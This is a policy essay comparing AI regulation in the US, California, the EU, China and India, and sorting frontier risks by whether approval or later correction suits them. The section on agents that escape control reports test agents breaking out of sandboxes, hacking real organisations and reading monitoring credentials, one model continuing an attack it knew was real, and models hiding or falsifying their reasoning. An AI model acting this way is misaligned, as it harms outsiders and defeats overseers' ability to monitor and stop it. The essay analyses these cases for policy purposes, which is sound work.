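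| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government, through a new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government, whose approval each covered model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators working inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a draft that would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Klobuchar wants government experts to help verify and test models. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI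 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Anthropic's draft, which Politico revealed in October, would make it much harder to stop a model. Only a judge could suspend one, and only if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

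These thresholds are hard to meet. The AI-run attack on print-management software in August hit 395 victims, half of them schools. The damage would have reached $1 billion only if the victims had lost an average of $2.5 million each. On the public evidence, a judge would probably have refused to suspend Fable 5 in June. Anthropic may see that as an advantage, since it thought the June recall was unjustified. It calls the draft's policies "sensible", but critics point out that it was helping to write the rules for its own industry. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill in Congress. It also reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part overriding state laws because it was "not precise enough".

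The draft's treatment of uncertainty is a more serious weakness than its numbers. In 2025, several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. A judge with only inconclusive tests like these could hardly find an imminent threat, so the model would stay on the market. Under a licensing law, the developer would have to resolve the doubt or add safeguards before release. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for closed models than for open-weight ones, because a court can still suspend a closed model when better evidence arrives.

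Three newer proposals would give the government more power, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of advanced models, making the administration's informal practice a legal licensing requirement. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it less likely to lock in a bad standard but leaves developers less sure what would get a model blocked.

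The draft SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and a House Republican, is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of the developer's research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three because it would let officials ban fully automated AI research.

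Their main complaint is that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, routine testing would begin in mid-2028. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after four to ten months, so by then anyone could probably download a model as capable as today's best closed models. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could require developers to report their internal models sooner, since handling reports needs far fewer staff.

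### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, but they don't need the state's permission to release it.

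Like Anthropic's draft, California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But under SB 53, these figures determine which risks a developer must assess, and that duty applies without proof that a disaster is imminent.

Unusually, SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and send the state a summary of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn from these summaries about a dangerous model before the public can use it. But the summaries depend on the developer's own judgment, and SB 53 doesn't let officials block a model's use if they disagree with an assessment.

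California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both states' deadlines start when the developer discovers or judges that an incident has happened, so they shorten the wait for a response but don't speed up detection.

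California's definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Thieves could therefore copy a model with dangerous hacking abilities without triggering the 15-day reporting deadline, even though a warning would be most useful in the first days after the theft. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count as an incident before anyone gets hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

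*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It defends the law's basic approach because making companies disclose evidence eases a version of Collingridge's dilemma by helping lawmakers write better rules later. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

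The report also finds that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, decide how to sort the reports, and build the expertise to check developers' assessments. The state also needs a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. The quality of the evidence depends heavily on these choices. A company that publishes a vague framework can follow it perfectly and reveal very little.

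California's penalties may also be too small to change a large company's decisions. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A company might pay that to avoid delaying a valuable model, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would probably deter it more.

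The state laws cover few deployments by companies other than the frontier developers. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model has no duties under SB 53, and neither does a developer whose model falls below the computing threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a powerful Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is six times the product of these two numbers, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of California's threshold. Later models are larger, but a rule based on computing power will keep missing developers that find more efficient ways to train.

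### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates both models and their uses. Its threshold for the most capable general-purpose models is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any serious risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, but it can't lawfully put off the safety work until after release.

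EU rules give open-weight models lighter documentation duties unless the models pose systemic risk. The rules are stricter on the most capable open models than Washington's framework, which excludes them. A European regulator could therefore examine a powerful open-weight model before release, if the developer cooperated and the Commission had enough staff to do it in time.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, which is much harder to treat as a routine expense than California's $1 million maximum.

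The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice accepted more precise deadlines for a first report:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

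Unlike California's law, the EU's code of practice treats a theft of model weights as a reportable incident even if no one has been hurt. Meta refused to sign the code. The EU AI Act still requires Meta to report serious incidents without "undue delay", but the company can argue about what that phrase means.

Internal use is harder for the Commission to regulate. The Act mainly applies once a developer puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that. The Commission has asked Anthropic and OpenAI about agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other systems, but The Next Web reported that some lawyers consider such tests exempt. If they are right, the Commission's powers over frontier models, the strongest of any government outside China, may not cover some of the most dangerous periods of a model's development.

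The Act also has rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring. Before selling a system for such a use, a provider must assess its risks, document how it works, provide for human oversight and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, the provider confirms this without an outside body. It must also register most of these systems in an EU database, monitor them after sale and normally report serious incidents within 15 days. National authorities can order a correction or recall.

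This combination is practical for the enormous number of applications because regulators don't have to review each one. But a provider that wrongly decides its system isn't high-risk may skip the assessment, and officials would then have to find the system some other way.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules for listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys, start on August 2, 2028. Discrimination and data protection laws already apply to a hiring tool, but until the high-risk rules start, its provider doesn't have to complete the AI Act's assessment before selling it. Companies are deploying many systems before the advance checks take effect, so the authorities will have to find the worst of them after release.

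### China's register

China's rules come closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The company tests the model for a long list of forbidden or harmful content, using a sample of at least 1,000 questions. Under the standard, at least 90% of the answers should be acceptable. Officials review the application and can refuse it.

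Much of this testing concerns political speech and other content the government wants to suppress, so passing it is weak evidence that a model won't help with hacking or biological weapons. The review system does show that a government can make many companies submit models for review without stopping their industry. Companies had filed 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025.

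Officials keep the work manageable by treating models and applications differently. An application that uses an already filed model generally needs only a simpler registration with local authorities. This is practical when thousands of products share one model, but it means officials look less closely at what each application does with the model.

Even though the government has unusual control over its internet, many AI products still avoid the register, and the regulator has to look for them. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and one of its first targets was services that had skipped filing or registration. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, agents and small programs that run inside other apps, about ten times the 346 services that had completed the full filing by the end of March. These two numbers can't be used to work out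 the share of products that had filed, because the campaign also dealt with products that broke other rules, such as apps for making fake nude images, and some of the products needed only local registration.

After release in China, providers must stop illegal content, correct the model and report the problem, and regulators can suspend a service. The rules don't apply to companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese developer can use an unfiled model internally. The filing system also gives officials no control over what someone in Brazil does with downloaded weights.

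### India's two-week approval rule

India briefly tried to require approval for a much wider range of AI. On March 1, 2024, after a controversy over what Google's Gemini said about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the information technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry gave them 15 days to report on what they had done.

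The advisory had almost none of the parts an approval system needs. It didn't define "unreliable", which could describe any language model, since they all make mistakes. It also gave officials no test to apply, and its legal force was doubtful. After start-ups and investors objected, a minister said it was aimed at large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label AI products that might give unreliable answers.

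India withdrew its approval rule before anyone could see how well it worked, so the episode is a warning about badly designed approval rules more than about approval in general. India has since relied more on correction after release. In February 2026 it required labels on realistic AI-generated media and gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. A platform can delete a fake video in that time, but the deadline doesn't require any change to the model that produced it.

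### The same deployment under different rules

Comparing the rules on particular deployments shows where the gaps overlap. The table leaves out general laws, such as anti-discrimination laws, which may also apply.

| Deployment | US framework | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers use their company's unreleased frontier model | Not covered | Regular risk summaries from large developers | Largely outside the Act until release | Not covered |
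| A developer publishes a frontier model's weights | Exempt if American | Published report | Testing and risk reduction | Covered when someone offers a public service with it |
| A business builds a public chatbot on another company's model | Not covered | Not covered | Must tell users that it is AI | Usually local registration |
| An employer screens job applicants with a downloaded model | Not covered | Not covered | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Not covered if only staff use it |

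The employer in the last row could start screening applicants with AI immediately, without telling any AI regulator. This lack of notice is probably tolerable for most internal tools, and a rejected applicant who learns of the screening can still complain under discrimination law.

The first row is more worrying because the developer's newest model may be more capable than anything on the market, and the people best placed to notice a problem work for the company. California gets quarterly summaries, so two months of internal use before release could fall entirely between two of them.

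## Which frontier AI risks can each approach handle?

Gaps in the rules matter much more for some harms than for others. If an employer uses a biased screening tool for a month, a regulator can make the employer stop and reconsider the rejected applicants. If engineers spend that month using an unreleased model that can break into other companies' computers, the model may do permanent damage before any official knows it exists. Six questions help determine which kind of oversight suits a risk.

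| Test | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Does the harm begin before release? | If it does, a check at release comes too late |
| Can anyone reverse it? | If not, later correction can protect only the next victim |
| Will anyone notice it? | Nobody can correct a harm that nobody has seen |
| Can investigators trace it to a system? | If not, they don't know what to repair or withdraw |
| Can anyone stop the system? | Somebody has to control the copies that are doing the harm |
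| Can those responsible pay? | If not, the threat of a lawsuit deters them less |

Correction after deployment works only if overseers notice the harm, trace its cause and stop it. If they had an 80% chance of managing each step, and the chances were independent, they would manage all three only about half the time. Approval can prevent harm without these steps, but only if a test detects the danger in advance and the harm would start after the check.

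### Help with biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models can give details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, but they found it hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits attackers. Because this evidence is about what models can do rather than about attacks, estimates of how likely an attack is are little more than guesses.

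The possible severity is much clearer. Nobody can reverse an epidemic, and no company could pay for the damage. People would notice the outbreak, but perhaps months after someone used the model to help make the virus, and the virus would carry no trace of the model. The developer of a closed model could still switch it off, but that would achieve little by then.

Approval is therefore the main tool. In the earlier calculation, nearly all of this harm would count as irreversible. Later correction can't prevent such harm, so even a test that missed half of the dangerous models would be valuable. When tests are inconclusive, a regulator could still require extra safeguards.

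Monitoring after release is still useful for one thing, catching people while they are preparing. Someone with instructions also needs materials, equipment and practice, so a developer that notices the conversations may have weeks to act. But false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Suppose a closed model has 500 million users, 50 of whom want to build a weapon, and a monitoring system flags 98% of those 50 and one in 10,000 of everyone else. Someone would then have to tell 49 would-be attackers apart from about 50,000 other people, such as students, scientists and novelists.

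Neither tool does much once thieves have copied the model or an open-weight model has caught up with it.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence that AI helps hackers is much stronger. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In February 2026, six months before the AI-run attack on print-management software, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and groups linked to governments were using general-purpose AI. They were unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

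Some of the damage is reversible. A school can restore its files from a backup, but it can't take back stolen records. Victims learn of extortion when the attacker demands payment, while spying can go unnoticed for much longer. In 2026, Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

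A victim that notices an attack may still not know which model was responsible. In July, Hugging Face detected, stopped and disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source the following week, but a criminal using a downloaded model would not have come forward.

A regulator can't approve a model's hacking ability for defense only, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. But an approval rule could require developers to give the model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. How much this helps depends on how many flaws the defenders fix before an open model has the same ability.

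After release, the developer of a closed model can ban customers who use it for cyberattacks, and software makers can keep fixing flaws. Both measures are needed, but neither stops a criminal who runs a downloaded model. Even if the police find him, he will rarely be able to pay for the damage.

### Agents that escape control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but events that summer made their judgement less reassuring.

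On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The agents were taking a hacking test and went looking for the answers. Two models took part, and the one mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release and later deactivated.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion 24 days later. This was a failure of triage, since the monitoring worked but staff misjudged what they saw.

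OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that the test environment had no internet connection, but it had an open one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. The earliest case dated from April and went unnoticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three incidents by the next day.

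The three Claude models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. The oldest identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. Another concluded that its target might be real but then returned to the view that everything was a simulation. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but cautions that three incidents can't establish a trend.

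By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). The total includes failed attempts and some tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. But some affected outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, so finding problems can lead to a correction before release if the developer chooses to make one.

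None of the disclosed incidents was a full loss of control, because the developers could still switch these models off. They may not always be able to. In July OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems and read credentials from its security monitoring tool. A more capable agent with such access might be able to interfere with the people trying to stop it. Nobody could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, though the companies can probably cover the damage so far.

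### Why a check at public release comes too late

A check at public release would not have covered OpenAI's prototype, because the company didn't plan to release it. Anthropic released two of the three models in its incidents, but a release check might not have helped with those either. It would have assessed the models with the safeguards customers get, while the tests ran without those safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

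An approval rule could make accidental intrusions during testing more common, because developers would run more tests of hacking ability if a regulator required them. About one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed entered somebody's systems. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce about 21 intrusions. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the rate came from a faulty test environment and should fall as developers secure their tests. Any regulator that requires dangerous tests should also set a standard for containing them.

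The models were being tested, not doing real work, so strictly speaking they were not internally deployed. A rule that applied only once engineers started using a model in their jobs would not have covered OpenAI's incident, and probably not Anthropic's either. The check has to come earlier, when a developer first gives a model tools and lets it act on its own for long periods.

Oversight may need to start even earlier, during training. According to Axios, OpenAI found that some models had received rewards in training after they got around the limits of their environment, and this may have taught them to do it again. By the time a model is up for release, its developer may have been reinforcing this behavior for months.

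Using a model for real work inside the company adds other dangers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often give their staff versions of a model that comply with any request. Developers may also let internal models read the company's code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Internal models can change continuously, without the numbered versions of a public product, so an assessment made in March may not describe the model in May. They also help build the next model, and if one introduced a flaw into its successor, a release check would have to catch a flaw the developer had missed.

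Outsiders have little chance of noticing any of this, because an internal product doesn't attract the complaints, press coverage and independent research that a public one does. Employees may be the only people who can raise an alarm. California's SB 53 protects some of those who do, but New York's RAISE Act does not, according to Kwon and Casper. Both laws cover internal use but rely on undefined terms such as "extensively".

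In other industries, oversight starts before anything goes on sale. American nuclear plants, for example, have inspectors working on site. For AI, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards they have and how the company governs them. With these disclosures, regulators would at least know that a model existed.

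European law may or may not cover the 2026 incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it might open in December or January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks, despite the AI Act's exemption for research. Kwon and Casper read the exemption as covering only systems built and used solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the Act's application to internal use as an open question.

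AI companies may soon use their most capable models only internally. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely, because they had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

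OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were.

Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from customers who would misuse it. It doesn't prevent the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and it leaves fewer people able to notice if that happens. Strict checks only at release would give developers a reason to keep models internal, because they could still sell products and research that those models had helped to make.

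Overseeing AI agents therefore requires both approval and discovery, starting well before release. Approval can require a secure environment and proof that the developer can shut the model down. Discovery has to rely mostly on the developer's own monitoring. Preferably, someone outside the company who isn't responsible for finishing the test would also see the alarms.

Both tools would fail against a model that could deceive its testers and monitors. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it. That evidence is thin, but if the sources are right, deception is the hardest risk in this section to oversee.

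### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and making sexual images of people without their consent. Bengio and colleagues found that these harms were well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or serious they were. The harm starts after the AI is released. Fraud victims usually notice that their money is gone, but someone shown in a fake image may not learn of it until after other people have seen it.

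Approval is poorly suited to preventing fraud. Any model that can write ordinary letters can also write a convincing fake letter from a bank, so a regulator would have to refuse every capable model. A bank can block a suspicious payment regardless of which model wrote the message that prompted it, and can sometimes recover the money. Most protection against fraud therefore comes from later correction, even though investigators can seldom trace a message to a model and the criminals are seldom held to account.

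Sexual deepfakes need more prevention, because nobody can recall an image that other people have copied. An app whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs has no benefit to weigh against the harm, so a regulator or an app store can refuse it. The developer of a general image generator can block such requests before release. Platforms then have to remove whatever gets through, and a deadline of a few hours, like India's, limits the copying. These measures don't stop someone from making the images at home with an old open-weight generator.

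### Harm to chatbot users

In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also accuse the company of misleading the public about its safety testing, and cite the rogue agents as well as the chatbot. They have not yet proved any of this in court. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

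If later correction works for any serious harm, it should work here. Families and doctors can see much of the harm, chat records can link it to the product, and one company can change the product for everybody and can probably pay compensation. The legal process was still slow.

By December 10, 2025, attorneys general from both parties had written to OpenAI and other developers, citing numerous incidents and demanding better safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Florida sued on June 1, 2026, apparently the first state to do so. Most of the eight states sued on October 14, ten months after the letter. The earlier calculation allowed 60 days for detection and repair together, so these states took about five times as long just to begin their cases.

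The threat of legal action may have worked faster than the lawsuits. In August, eight months after the letter and two months after Florida sued, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The order of events doesn't prove that the letter or the lawsuit caused the change. The states' allegations may all concern events before August, but the new protections still have to be tested, as do repairs to Waymo's software. In October Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said that some of the protections didn't work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

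A court can order a company to change its practices as well as pay penalties. The eight states suing OpenAI want both financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida also wants to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

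Such lawsuits can succeed. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. By then Instagram had been open to the public for almost 16 years. Lawsuits can protect future users this way, but they can't bring back a child who has died. A court may also struggle to decide what a chatbot caused, since a transcript records what the chatbot wrote but doesn't show what the user would have done without it.

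Officials reacted faster to the rogue agents. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The company had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion 13 days earlier. One dramatic event is easier to act on than thousands of private conversations, even if the conversations did more harm.

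Approval could prevent the more predictable failures. Testers can pose as a suicidal teenager in thousands of conversations, and a regulator could reject a chatbot that gives dangerous answers. Testing would still miss rare harms, as drug trials do. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 3,000 people would have about a 3% chance of including a single case, but a product with 100 million users would harm 1,000 of them. Chatbots with very large audiences therefore need tests before release and quick correction afterwards.

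### Slow social harms

Some harms don't produce an incident that anyone could report. AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show increased loneliness and less contact with other people. Early evidence also suggests that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust its answers without checking. Researchers can't easily tell how much AI contributes to these harms, because lonely people may be more likely to download a companion app.

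Dependence does badly on almost every test. It may build up over years without anyone noticing, and a person who uses three chatbots can't tell which one caused it. If one company withdraws its product, users can move to another. A court would have trouble deciding who owes whom money. Some of the harm may be reversible, which is the best reason for tolerating a slow response.

A trial before release would have to be long and very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of lonely people from 10% to 11%, researchers would need about 15,000 people with the chatbot and 15,000 without it. A company with millions of users could run that study after release, for example by switching off the features that encourage long conversations for some of them. The harm can therefore be discovered after release, but only if the company looks for it and publishes what it finds. By then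 many people may depend on the product, and withdrawing it would hurt them, as it hurt Replika's users in Italy.

Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. No single model causes such a change, so a regulator could not prevent it by refusing to approve one model or reverse it by recalling one. Governments would have to respond through education, taxes and welfare.

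### Sorting the risks

Sometimes a regulator's main obstacle is who made the model, regardless of the harm it might do. If the developer has no staff, customers or money in the regulator's country, the regulator can't make it submit a model for approval, fix a fault or pay for damage. The regulator can act against local companies that host the model, but can't easily act against a person who has downloaded it.

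The table treats these models as a separate risk. A judgement marked "thin" could easily change with better evidence.

| Oversight | Risk | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly approval | Help with biological weapons from models not yet released | Irreversible and hard to trace | Thin: tests measure models' knowledge better than attackers' chances |
| Mainly discovery | Fraud | Tests can't separate it from ordinary writing | Thin on how common it is |
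| Both | Cyberattacks with closed models | Defenders need early access, and developers can ban attackers | Strong |
| Both | Agents that escape during tests or internal use | Harm starts before release, and no test finds every fault | Strong that it happens, thin on how bad it could get |
| Both | Sexual deepfakes | Copies are permanent, but platforms can limit their spread | Thin on how common they are |
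| Both | Harm to chatbot users | Tests find common failures, and wide use reveals rare ones | Thin on how often chatbots cause the harm |
| Neither | Dependence and other slow social harms | Hard to notice or trace to one system | Thin |
| Neither | Models that deceive both testers and monitors | Both tools rely on what people can observe | Thin: anonymous accounts |
| Neither | Dangerous models that people have already downloaded or stolen, or whose developers are outside the regulator's reach | Nobody with authority can refuse or withdraw them | Strong |

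The most serious objection to this sorting is that regulators make decisions about whole models, and one model can pose almost every risk in the table. The same model may be able to comfort a lonely teenager, find software flaws and explain how to grow a virus. If a regulator releases it because chatbot harms are correctable, the public also gets access to the biological knowledge. If the regulator holds it back because of the biology, nobody gets the chatbot. Regulators would then treat each model according to its most dangerous ability, and nearly every frontier model would end up in the first row.

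The risks also make one another worse. A model that is good at hacking is better at escaping a test environment, and it could help thieves steal another model's weights. A risk that approval had contained would then move to the last row of the table.

Developers of closed models can partly separate the risks by offering versions with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A regulator could then approve each version for particular users, as long as the safeguards hold. This is impossible with open weights, because anyone who downloads the model for one purpose can use it for all the others. The objection is therefore close to decisive for open-weight models, which regulators should judge by their most dangerous ability.

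Regulating a model according to its most dangerous ability can also block beneficial uses. If a regulator withholds a model from everyone because of its biological knowledge, open-source maintainers can't use it to work through their backlog of security flaws.

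## How could oversight be designed for deployments it did not approve?

A regulator can reduce that loss by approving particular decisions instead of whole models. For example, it could refuse to let a developer publish a model's weights but let open-source maintainers use the model on the developer's servers. Most other deployments could go ahead without approval, as long as someone can find and repair the harmful ones.

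### When to ask for permission

Approval makes most sense for decisions that nobody can take back. The clearest example is publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological or hacking abilities. Other examples are giving the public access to such a model and letting a very capable model work on its own inside the company with internet access. If six developers each faced ten of these decisions a year, a specialist regulator would have 60 cases, few enough to examine closely. Each case would still delay the developer by some weeks.

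Developers have already written rules like this for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that tests AI models, covers the policies of 12 companies. The policies set thresholds at which a model's ability would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards, and conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. A regulator could start with the same thresholds, but it wouldn't let a company decide whether its own model had crossed one.

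Lighter rules are enough for most other deployments.

| Rule | Suitable deployment | What happens before use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities | The developer waits for a decision | Weeks of delay |
| Provisional permission | An agent that can change patient records | The hospital starts small, with limits and an end date | Monitoring the trial |
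| Notification | A new closed frontier model with no known dangerous abilities | The developer sends its evidence and goes ahead | Preparing the evidence |
| Registration | A tool that summarises meetings | The owner fills in a short form | A few minutes |

Notification gives officials information without making the developer wait. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before a public release. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If a developer claimed that its safeguards stop novices from getting help with pathogens, a jailbreak that defeats those safeguards would be an incident even if nobody had misused it. However, a developer could reduce what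 it has to report by claiming less, so the regulator would have to specify which claims every developer must make.

With provisional permission, an organisation starts small and must earn the right to expand. A hospital might let an agent update records on one ward for three months while a doctor checks every change. California already limits robotaxi fleets in a similar way. The permission should end automatically unless the organisation produces the promised evidence, because regulators have trouble collecting it later, as they did with the unfinished studies of drugs approved in 2008.

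Everything else could go ahead by default, but the owner would have to register the system and record who is responsible for it, which model it uses, what it can read and change, and how to switch it off. If 10,000 organisations each registered five applications and each entry took 15 minutes, each organisation would spend an hour and a quarter. Reviewing the same 50,000 applications for 40 hours each would take two million hours, a year's work for more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

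People who ignore approval rules may also ignore a register, but they have less reason to, because registering takes minutes and doesn't delay their work. A regulator could also offer benefits to those who register, such as warnings about faults in the models they use and lower penalties if something goes wrong.

### Finding what nobody registered

Security companies found the open Power Apps portals and the exposed OpenClaw agents by scanning the internet. A government could pay for regular scans instead of relying on companies that happen to be looking. Internet scans can't detect an agent on an office computer, so employers also need detection software on their own machines.

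Such software can easily become surveillance of staff, but employers can limit the intrusion by recording which programs run rather than what people type into them. They can also delete the results after a few weeks and keep them from managers who decide on pay and discipline. Better still, a hospital can monitor access to patient records instead of monitoring staff, and look into any program that opens the records without permission. Some loss of privacy remains, but it is easier to justify for computers that hold medical records than for a marketing team's laptops.

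Outside researchers can find faults that owners and scanners miss, if developers give them access and promise not to sue them for careful work. The developer pays for the access and for staff to answer the reports. In return, researchers should test live systems harmlessly, as Deng and colleagues did, and tell the operator exactly where the faults are. Lovable and Wix complained that RedAccess had not given them those details.

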